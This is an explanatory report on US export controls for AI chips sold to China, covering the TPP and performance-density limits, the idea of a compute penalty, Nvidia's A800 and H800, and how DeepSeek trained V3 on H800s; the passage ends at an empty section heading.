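# Nvidia's AI chips for China and the extra cost of computing under US export controls

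## How AI chips are measured, restricted and priced

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China by setting numerical limits on their performance. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, has built several chips for Chinese customers that fall just below these limits. How much a chip raises a customer's costs depends on which aspects of its performance Nvidia reduced. The same chip can make one kind of AI work several times more expensive without raising the cost of another.

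Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which takes many small calculations at the same time. AI models need similar computing, because a model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and building or using it mostly means multiplying large blocks of numbers. Developers typically put eight GPUs in a server and connect the servers into a cluster. The largest clusters hold more than 200,000 chips.

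### Operations, memory and links

A chip's operations per second measure how fast it multiplies and adds. Its memory bandwidth measures how fast it reads and writes its attached memory. On most data-centre chips this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory mounted beside the processor. Interconnect bandwidth measures how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips; Nvidia's link for this is NVLink. Any of the three can limit how fast a job runs, depending on the job.

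In training, the process that builds a model, the chip reads a weight once and applies it to many pieces of text. The arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so operations per second usually limit the speed. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, has two stages. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the first stage, prefill, as similar to training, since the model takes in the whole prompt at once and computing speed is often the limit. The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must read the weights from memory again at every step, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

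Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, can compute much faster than it can fetch data from memory. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second. The chip can therefore do about 412 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Engineers call this ratio the ridge point. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), a job uses the chip's full speed only if it needs more operations per byte than the ridge point. Decode for a single user needs about two, one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte weight, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

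Operators use more of the chip's computing capacity by batching, which means serving many users together so that the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once. By the same arithmetic, an H200 would need about 200 simultaneous users to reach full capacity. In practice it needs more, because each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text and that users cannot share. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* cites measurement studies that found decoding still limited by memory bandwidth at large batch sizes.

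The computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has been growing faster than their memory for years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that computing speed rose roughly sevenfold and memory bandwidth roughly fourfold between the A100 and the B200, two Nvidia chips four years apart. If a chip maker meets export rules by cutting operations per second and leaving the memory alone, the chip therefore loses capacity that decode mostly does not use.

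Interconnect bandwidth matters because large models do not fit on one chip. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results in bulk, and a slow link leaves processors waiting. Large models also need several chips for decode, but Ma and Patterson point out that the messages between chips are then often small and frequent, so the delay on each message matters more than the link's bandwidth. A cut in link bandwidth therefore probably harms training more than decode.

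Mixture-of-experts models, a popular design, are an exception. They divide their weights among many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the experts sit on different chips, every token causes traffic between chips. According to Nvidia figures reported by the Institute for Progress, the share of their computing speed that H200s used fell by a factor of 3.5 when the group working on such a model grew from eight chips to 64. Eight is the most that NVLink joins in the H200 systems on sale. Nvidia chose a hard case, a large model that had to answer each user very fast. Industry experts told the institute that small mixture-of-experts models lose little or nothing, as do dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

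Analysts disagree about what training requires of a chip. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, holds that it needs high memory bandwidth as well as high speed, whereas the Institute for Progress treats speed alone as the usual bottleneck. Part of the disagreement comes from McGuire's use of "memory bandwidth" for everything that flows on and off the chip, including communication between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, defines memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth separately in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Memory bandwidth covers traffic between the processor and its memory chips. Interconnect bandwidth covers all the chip's other inputs and outputs, added up in both directions, except links to chips in the same package.

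### Number formats, TPP and performance density

A chip's operations per second depend on how many bits it uses to store each number, so a speed figure means little without the number format. The common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Halving the number of bits halves the memory each number takes up and typically doubles the speed of a chip that supports the smaller format, but it also increases calculation errors. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports formats down to FP8. The later Blackwell generation also supports FP4.

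A chip without FP4 arithmetic can still get part of the benefit by storing the weights in memory as 4-bit numbers and converting them to 8 bits for the calculation. This doesn't speed up the arithmetic, but it halves the weight data the chip has to read, and reading from memory is the bottleneck in decode.

To compare chips across formats, BIS uses a measure that multiplies speed by size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as follows:

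TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the trillions of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet, multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100, 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second times 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.

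Two further rules prevent a manufacturer from choosing a favorable figure. If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses the highest TPP among them. BIS also uses the chip's speed on ordinary ("dense") data, not the higher speed some chips reach by skipping zeros when the data contains many of them.

TPP is the same in every format if a chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. This proportion no longer holds on newer chips. According to the Institute for Progress's server figures, one B300, a Blackwell chip, does about 4,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 13,500 trillion in FP4, three times as many. Its TPP, calculated from its FP4 speed, is 54,000, or 3.4 times that of the H100, but a developer who works in FP8 gets only 2.3 times the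 H100's speed. The institute therefore warns against comparing TPP between generations, because FP4 operations can't directly replace FP8 operations in many jobs.

TPP also doesn't measure a chip's memory or its links to other chips. It is a theoretical peak, and chips differ in how close they come to it. McGuire gives the example of the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei. It has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP, but the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek put its actual performance at 60 percent of the H100's.

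Buyers could also get around a limit on TPP alone by buying more, smaller chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rule bars chips with a TPP of 10,000 or more, and that a chip with a TPP of exactly 10,000 measures 800 square millimetres. A manufacturer could offer a half-size chip with a TPP of 5,000, and two of them would do the work of the barred chip. BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to close this gap. Both chips have a density of 12.5, so a limit on density would bar both. To get under the limit, the manufacturer would have to spread the same 5,000 over a larger area. Using the full 800 square millimetres would lower the density to 6.25 but take twice as much silicon for each unit of computing. Only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced manufacturing counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't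 lower the density by adding cheap, older circuitry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, in its summary of the 2023 rule, describes the density test as "designed to preempt future workarounds." The same rule dropped interconnect bandwidth, which was part of the original test. Chip designers have begun to treat such limits as engineering constraints. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) studies chips under caps on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density.

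### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS keep a list of controlled goods, forbid unauthorised exports of them and grant licences. Entry 3A090 of that list sets the numerical limits for AI chips. Only chips that reach those limits need a licence under that entry, and whether BIS grants one depends on the policy under which it reviews the application.

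Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies involved judge each application on its merits. A presumption of denial works mostly by discouraging companies from applying. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

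Case-by-case review still restricts exports heavily. Under the 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter must show, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. BIS can also refuse a license. But the policy change widened the choice of chips that a Chinese buyer might legally obtain, without any change to the chips or to the limits in entry 3A090.

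### The compute penalty

The cost of all this to a Chinese buyer is the compute penalty: the extra cost of obtaining a given amount of useful AI computing with the best chip that the buyer may legally obtain, instead of with the frontier chip, the most powerful Nvidia data-centre chip on sale in the United States at the time. As a formula:

compute penalty = (price of permitted chip ÷ its useful performance) ÷ (price of frontier chip ÷ its useful performance) − 1

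A result of 0.5 means that the same computing costs 50 percent more with the permitted chip, and a negative result means that it costs less.

The penalty depends mostly on what counts as "useful performance", which varies with the job. For training, it is operations per second in a format that developers actually use, and for decode, it is mainly memory bandwidth. Interconnect bandwidth has an indirect effect. Suppose a permitted chip has the same price and speed as the frontier chip but slower links, and waiting for data cuts its training speed to 80 percent of the frontier chip's. The penalty is then 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 25 percent, although the two chips have the same TPP.

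There are three ways to state the gap, and they can give very different answers. The following prices and specifications are invented.

| | Frontier chip | Permitted chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 5 TB/s |
| Price, with a share of the server | $28,000 | $14,000 |
| Networking per chip | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Electricity over the chip's life | $4,000 | $3,000 |
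| Total per chip | $40,000 | $25,000 |

The frontier chip is four times as fast as the permitted chip and costs twice as much. A buyer who needs the speed of 1,000 frontier chips would therefore pay $56 million for 4,000 permitted chips instead of $28 million, a penalty of 100 percent. If the two chips had the same price, the penalty would be 300 percent. The larger number of chips also makes the rest of the cluster more expensive, because each chip needs its own network connection, however slow it is, and the 4,000 chips together use three times as much electricity as the 1,000 frontier chips. The whole cluster costs $100 million instead of $40 million, which raises the penalty to 150 percent.

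For decode the same two chips compare quite differently. Matching the memory bandwidth of 1,000 frontier chips takes only 1,600 permitted ones.

| To match 1,000 frontier chips | Training | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted chips needed | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Penalty counting servers only | 100% | −20% |
| Penalty counting the whole cluster | 150% | 0% |

Training models with this chip costs two and a half times the American price, while generating answers with it (decode) costs no more than an American competitor would pay. This is because the chip lost three quarters of its speed but well under half of its memory bandwidth, and it sells for half the price. Inference also includes prefill, which depends on speed as training does, so the extra cost for a service that handles long prompts and gives short answers would be somewhere in between.

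The gap between real chips also depends on the measure used. For one pair, Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gap of 23.6 times in TPP per chip but 5.16 times in TPP per dollar. The Institute for Progress estimates the cost of a whole cluster. It starts from an American cluster in which servers make up 71 percent of the cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent, based on data from the research group Epoch AI on 41 clusters used to train leading models. It then works out how many servers of another type would give the same speed, and scales server costs by relative price, networking costs by the number of chips and energy costs by power draw. Because networking costs rise with the number of chips, a weaker chip compares less favorably by this method than its price alone would suggest.

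All such estimates are weakened by uncertainty about prices. Nvidia typically publishes no list price for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar analysis because they lacked reliable prices. The Institute for Progress uses cloud rental rates instead, assuming that a server that rents for half as much also costs half as much to buy. That assumption is reasonable for chips with a broad American rental market but less reliable for a chip sold only in China. Nvidia can also reduce the cost penalty of a less capable chip by discounting it, without any new engineering.

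The benchmark also changes with training methods. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no leading company using Blackwell's full FP4 speed to train large models, so it used FP8 as its standard. Once American developers train at that speed, the B300's useful speed rises by up to three times, and the penalty on any permitted chip without FP4 grows accordingly, even if export rules and chip prices stay the same.

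Finally, buyers often cannot get as many chips as they need, and a price penalty does not measure that shortage. The January 2026 rule caps a product's exports to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP. Manufacturing also limits supply, because older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory and factory capacity. Chinese suppliers cannot make up the shortfall. McGuire estimates that Huawei, even on very generous assumptions, made about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing as its biggest constraint. In the invented example, a training company that needs 4,000 permitted chips but can get only 1,000 still pays a 150 percent penalty on those 1,000, and it cannot buy the other three quarters of the computing it needs.

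## The A800 and the October 2022 limit on chip-to-chip links

The A800 was the first chip Nvidia altered to meet the US limits. It was an A100 with slower links to other chips. The A100 had been Nvidia's leading data-centre chip since 2020, and its successor, the H100, was about to go on sale when the US imposed the restrictions.

### The August notice and the October rule

The US government restricted the A100 and the forthcoming H100 before it published any numerical limit. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that exporting either chip to China, Hong Kong or Russia would need a licence from that day on. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. According to Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA’s A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022), the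 requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia could therefore work out, six weeks before the public rule, that a chip below that level on either measure would need no licence. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the head of export administration at BIS, declined to confirm that the agency had sent any such notices.

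BIS put its general rule on public display on 7 October 2022, and the limits on chips took effect on 21 October. The new list entry, 3A090, covered only chips that met two conditions. The first applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The second required a TPP, a measure of speed that BIS named only a year later, of at least 4,800. Most applications to export a chip that met both conditions faced a presumption of denial, while a chip that met only one needed no licence under this entry.

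BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls, arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. Kendler added that the United States now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, rather than just a relative advantage. She also said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to minimize disruption to ordinary trade.

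The two-part test kept the rule narrow. A supercomputer or a large AI cluster needs chips that are both fast and well connected, and the condition on links exempted powerful chips that mostly work alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, was fast enough to meet the condition on speed but had no NVLink.

### How the A800 fell outside the rule

Nvidia's data sheet lists the A100's speed as 312 trillion FP16 operations per second on dense data, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The A100's NVLink bandwidth was 600 GB/s. The chip met both conditions, but it exceeded the limit on speed by only 4 percent.

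Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed in the A800 but cut the NVLink bandwidth by a third. FiberMall, a seller of network equipment, says the A100 has twelve links of 50 GB/s each and the A800 has eight. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists the same total of 400 GB/s and a peak speed of 623.8 trillion operations per second. That matches the 624 trillion Nvidia quotes for the A100 using FP16 on data with many zeros.

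| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,800 | about 4,990 | about 4,990 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 600 GB/s, including other inputs and outputs | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Needed a licence for China under 3A090 | | Yes | No |

The rule counted all inputs and outputs toward the limit, including PCIe, the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server. PCIe adds 64 GB/s, which brings the A800's total to 464 GB/s. Nvidia could have kept ten links and still stayed under 600 GB/s.

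Nvidia could also have kept the A100's links at full speed and slowed its processing by 4 percent. One likely reason it didn't is that slower links would also work for the H100, whose TPP of about 15,800 would otherwise have had to fall by 70 percent to get under the limit.

The A800 became public in November 2022, when Chinese server makers began to advertise it. Nvidia confirmed the chip to Reuters, and *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point matters because the rule includes the phrase "programmable to have". A chip with all twelve links intact could still have been programmed to reach 600 GB/s, so it would have needed a licence even if software held the links to 400 GB/s. Nvidia told AI Business that the hardware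 itself kept the A800 within the limit (*Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

### What the slower links cost in training

Developers divide training between the chips in a server in two main ways. In data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text. Each chip works out how much every weight should change, and the chips then average these corrections, called gradients, so the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism, used for models too large for one chip, splits each layer between the chips. Each multiplication then leaves every chip with only a partial sum, and the chips must add these sums together before continuing.

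With two thirds of the A100's bandwidth, the A800 takes one and a half times as long to exchange the same data. In a hypothetical training step, an A100 spends 80 milliseconds computing and 20 exchanging results, while an A800 spends 80 and 30. If the chips stop computing during the exchange, the step grows from 100 to 110 milliseconds. If they can do both at once, the step lasts as long as the slower task, which is 80 milliseconds of computing on either chip. The table also includes a job with three times as much data to exchange.

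| Time per step on the A100 | Overlap | A100 | A800 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms computing, 20 ms exchange | None | 100 ms | 110 ms | 10% |
| 80 ms computing, 20 ms exchange | Full | 80 ms | 80 ms | 0% |
| 80 ms computing, 60 ms exchange | None | 140 ms | 170 ms | 21% |
| 80 ms computing, 60 ms exchange | Full | 80 ms | 90 ms | 12.5% |

When computation and data exchange do not overlap, a step takes longer on the A800 by half the time the A100 spends on exchange. A job that only exchanged data would take 50 percent longer, which is the most that the cut in link speed can slow any job.

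In practice, the share depends on the kind of exchange. Sending gradients overlaps well with computing, because a chip finishes the gradients for the model's last layers first and can send them while it works back through the earlier ones. Sending partial sums is harder to overlap with computing, because the next multiplication has to wait for them.

The chips' specifications allow a rough estimate for partial sums. Let *h* be the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Training one layer on one token takes about 72*h*² operations, or 9*h*² for each of eight chips. The chips combine partial sums four times per layer, and with 16-bit numbers and the usual method each chip sends about 14*h* bytes in total. If the chips compute at half their peak speed and the links run at their full one-way rate, then for each token and layer:

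computing time = 9*h*² ÷ 156 trillion operations per second

exchange time = 14*h* ÷ 300 GB/s on the A100, or 14*h* ÷ 200 GB/s on the A800

| Model width | Computing | Exchange, A100 | Exchange, A800 | Extra time without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.97 µs | 0.19 µs | 0.29 µs | 8% |
| 8,192 | 3.87 µs | 0.38 µs | 0.57 µs | 4.5% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 8.71 µs | 0.57 µs | 0.86 µs | 3% |

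Wider models lose less performance to the slower links, because computation grows with the square of the model's width, while the data exchanged between chips grows only in proportion to the width. The narrowest model in the table is also the least likely to need splitting across eight chips.

These percentages are calculated from rated link speeds, not measured. Real links run somewhat slower, which would raise the percentages, while any overlap between data transfer and computation would lower them. Training on A800s instead of A100s therefore plausibly costs 0 to 10 percent more, if the chips are priced the same. The extra cost could be higher for mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens from chip to chip. For many jobs, the slower links added about as much cost as the 4 percent reduction in processing speed that would also have satisfied the rule.

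Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. But NVLink mostly connects chips inside a server. Data travels between servers over a separate network, which is much slower than even the A800's NVLink and was not affected by the cut, so the loss does not build up as a cluster grows. According to Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Downgraded A800 GPU For China Hits Retail For 100,000 RMB*, the server version of the A800 worked in NVLink groups of up to eight, against 16 for the A100, but eight was already the usual number in a server.

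The penalty for decode was close to zero. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the chip's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or virtually unchanged.

### The "70 percent" figure

A widely circulated claim is that the A800 runs at 70 percent of the A100's speed, which would be a much larger loss. In English, the figure goes back to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* (May 2023), which credits it to a brief story on the Chinese site MyDrivers and describes no test. The article lists speeds for the A800 that are the A100's published speeds minus about 30 percent, several of them with question marks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* (2023) repeats the claim from the same source.

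The figure is wrong for computing speed. It contradicts Nvidia's data sheet and makes little sense under the rule. A 30 percent cut would have lowered the A100's performance under the rule from 4,992 to about 3,500, far below the limit, and Nvidia would have had no reason to slow the links. Tom's Hardware overlooked this because its article described only a separate limit on supercomputers and stated that the US had not capped the performance of individual chips.

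The figure could still be true, but only of an extreme job. By the arithmetic above, an A800 falls to 70 percent of an A100's speed when the A100 spends about 86 percent of its time exchanging data. Perhaps someone mistook the ratio of the link speeds, 400 to 600 or 67 percent, for that of the chips' overall performance. Tom's Hardware itself later wrote, in *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, that the A800 was "not too far behind" the full chip.

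### Prices and sales

The A800's price probably mattered more to Chinese buyers than its slower links. Mujtaba reported that it sold for as much as the A100 or more. A buyer who paid 10 percent extra for a chip that trained 5 percent slower would have paid about 15 percent more for the same training, mostly because of the higher price. In mid-2023, rumours of tighter export rules raised the price of one version by more than any likely loss from the slower links. It rose from about 90,000 yuan ($12,400) to nearly 110,000 ($15,000) in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*.

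The A100 was also no longer Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in the quarter that ended on 30 October 2022, and until the H800 followed in 2023, the A800 was the best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally buy. The H100 does about 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, 3.2 times as many as the A800. Mujtaba put its retail price at close to $40,000, so at $12,400 for an A800, the two chips cost about the same for a given speed. But matching the H100's speed took 3.2 times as many chips and network connections. It also took 1.8 times the electricity, since an A800 uses 400 watts and an H100 uses 700. An A800 cluster would have cost roughly 50 percent more than an equally fast H100 cluster, by the Institute for Progress's method for whole clusters. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for the links, because it relies on retail prices from a time of shortage.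 It still suggests that Chinese developers lost far more by missing the H100 than by using a modified A100.

The A800 protected much of Nvidia's business in China. The company had warned that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter. It later reported in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that sales of alternative products in China had largely offset the decline caused by the restrictions. Nvidia still took a $702 million charge for excess inventory, which it attributed largely to lower data-centre demand in China.

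In its report for the quarter that ended in April 2023, Nvidia warned investors that the US government could restrict the A800 and H800 at any time and leave the company with stock it could not sell. Fortune (2024) described the chips made to comply with the 2022 rule as offering the same advanced capabilities as the restricted ones. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the condition on chip-to-chip links.

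## The H800 and what DeepSeek did with it

As it had with the A100, Nvidia slowed the H100's links to other chips, left its AI computing speed unchanged and sold the result in China as the H800. For about seven months in 2023, Chinese companies could buy a chip that computed as fast as the frontier chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American models of the time. Analysts still disagree about what this means for export controls.

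### What Nvidia cut

When Nvidia confirmed the H800 in March 2023, it declined to say how the chip differed from the H100. Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China* cites a Chinese industry source who put the link speed at about half the H100's. The correct speed is 400 GB/s, though some sources give 450, exactly half of the H100's 900. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, gives 400 GB/s for the server version, and the Lenovo Press product guide lists the same speed for the plug-in card. Both 400 and 450 GB/s would have been legal, because adding the 128 GB/s of the chip's PCIe connection gives totals of 528 and 578 GB/s, below the October 2022 limit of 600.

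Nvidia also cut the card's speed on 64-bit numbers by 97 percent. That precision is needed for scientific simulations but not for AI models. The cut did not help the chip get under the limit in entry 3A090, because the H100 reaches its highest TPP in smaller number formats. Nvidia probably made the cut because the 2022 rule separately restricted supercomputers, which BIS defined partly by their 64-bit speed.

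| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth, server version | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth, card | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second, server version | 989 trillion | about 988 trillion |
| FP8 operations per second, card | 1,513 trillion | 1,513 trillion |
| 64-bit operations per second, card | 26 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, card | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |

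The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet. The 16-bit speed of the H800's server version follows from DeepSeek's training records. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip did 432 trillion operations per second, or 43.73 percent of its peak. The H800's TPP was therefore about 15,800, the same as the H100's and more than three times the limit of 4,800.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 when Nvidia confirmed it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. On 17 October 2023 Nvidia (2023) told investors that a new US rule covered the chip and would take effect 30 days after publication. But on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. By then Nvidia had already delivered its Chinese orders for 2023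 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023).

Nvidia did not publish sales figures for the H800. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion for the year to October 2023. That total includes the A800 and products not used for AI.

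### Why the slow links cost more than on the A800

The A800 and the H800 have the same link speed, 400 GB/s, but the H800 computes about 3.2 times as fast, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. The H800's link speed was also cut more than the A800's. A data exchange takes 2.25 times as long on an H800 as on an H100, but only 1.5 times as long on an A800 as on an A100.

The table extends the A800 estimate to the H800, again for tensor parallelism across eight chips with no overlap between computing and exchange.

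| Model width | Extra time, A800 against A100 | Extra time, H800 against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8% | 37% |
| 7,168 (DeepSeek-V3) | 5% | 24% |
| 8,192 | 4.5% | 22% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 3% | 15% |

These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic. Computing in FP8 halves the computing time, but the time spent exchanging partial sums stays the same if they are kept in 16 bits. The loss at DeepSeek-V3's width then rises from 24 to about 40 percent. A company that trained on H800s the same way as on H100s could therefore lose much of the chips' speed.

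### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, fourteen months after H800 exports ended. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the main stage of training took less than two months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of each stage, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

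| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's total excludes salaries, earlier research, and trial runs with different designs, algorithms and data. Its table includes $10,000 for post-training, although CSIS writes that the figure leaves post-training out. The total counts only the hours the run used, but DeepSeek needed a whole cluster, and the network alone for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million by Zhao and colleagues' estimates.

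Spending on the company's full stock of chips was far higher. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and Liang has since reportedly said the number of chips was much lower.

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, although some commentators doubted that so few hours could produce such a model. Zhao and colleagues put the training work at about 250 billion operations per token. To process 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip has to average about 386 trillion operations per second, or 39 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is a plausible rate. This check relies on DeepSeek's token count, which nobody outside the company can verify.

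*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality from the American company Meta, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3 took on H800s. Most of that difference comes from the models rather than the chips. Both were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all of its weights for every token and needs 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as V3. DeepSeek's H800s did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's H100s, or slightly more. But DeepSeek trained in FP8, which in theory doubles the speed and which no earlier open model of that size had used in training. Some of that gain probably made up for time lost on communication.

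### How DeepSeek worked around the links

DeepSeek first gave up tensor parallelism in training because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, it is inefficient on the H800's limited NVLink. It used pipeline parallelism instead, dividing the model's 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips. The chips then pass on results once per stage, whereas tensor parallelism requires them to combine partial sums several times in every layer. But each chip must hold whole layers, or at least whole experts, which takes more memory. DeepSeek made room by storing some data in FP8, recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and moving a spare copy of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory.

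The experts still caused heavy traffic. Each expert layer has 256 experts, spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and sends each token to eight of them. Traffic between servers runs over a network called InfiniBand, which has a peak of 50 GB/s. NVLink, which connects the chips inside each server, reached about 160 GB/s in one direction in practice, out of a theoretical 200. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, it would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts in at most four servers. InfiniBand carries one copy of the token to each of these servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers, although a token may miss some of its best-matched experts.

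According to the technical report's figures, NVLink on the H800 can deliver a token to 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to bring it to the server. V3 needs about two per server, so NVLink usually had capacity to spare and InfiniBand limited the speed of the exchange. Each server has eight fast InfiniBand cards, the same number that is common in large H100 clusters, although Zhao and colleagues present them as compensation for the slower NVLink. Limiting each token to four servers would have saved time on H100 clusters too.

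Even with less traffic, the chips needed about as much time for communication as for computing. If they had done one after the other, their processors would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe to run the two together. It divides the work on each batch of text into four parts: attention (the step in which the model relates tokens to one another), sending tokens to the experts, the experts' own calculations, and collecting the results. It then pairs a batch moving forward through the model with another moving backward, the stage in which the chips calculate corrections to the weights. While one batch's data is in transit, the chip computes for the other.

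According to the technical report, this hides nearly all the communication between experts. It works only if communication takes no longer than computing, and each chip must hold two copies of its weights. Chips were still idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step while they waited for work from the previous stage of the pipeline.

Communication still uses some of the chip's processing capacity when it overlaps with computation, because the chip has to manage the traffic. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks for this work, which included passing data between InfiniBand and NVLink, adding up results from the experts and converting number formats. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the technical report that this limits computing speed and leaves the blocks' matrix-multiplication circuits unused. They asked chip makers to build separate hardware for the task.

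DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts in FP8, which halved the amount of data for that step. It tried to go further with its own number format, LogFMT, which worked well in tests on smaller models. But DeepSeek dropped the format because converting numbers to and from it could add 50 to 100 percent to the overhead.

### The compute penalty on the H800

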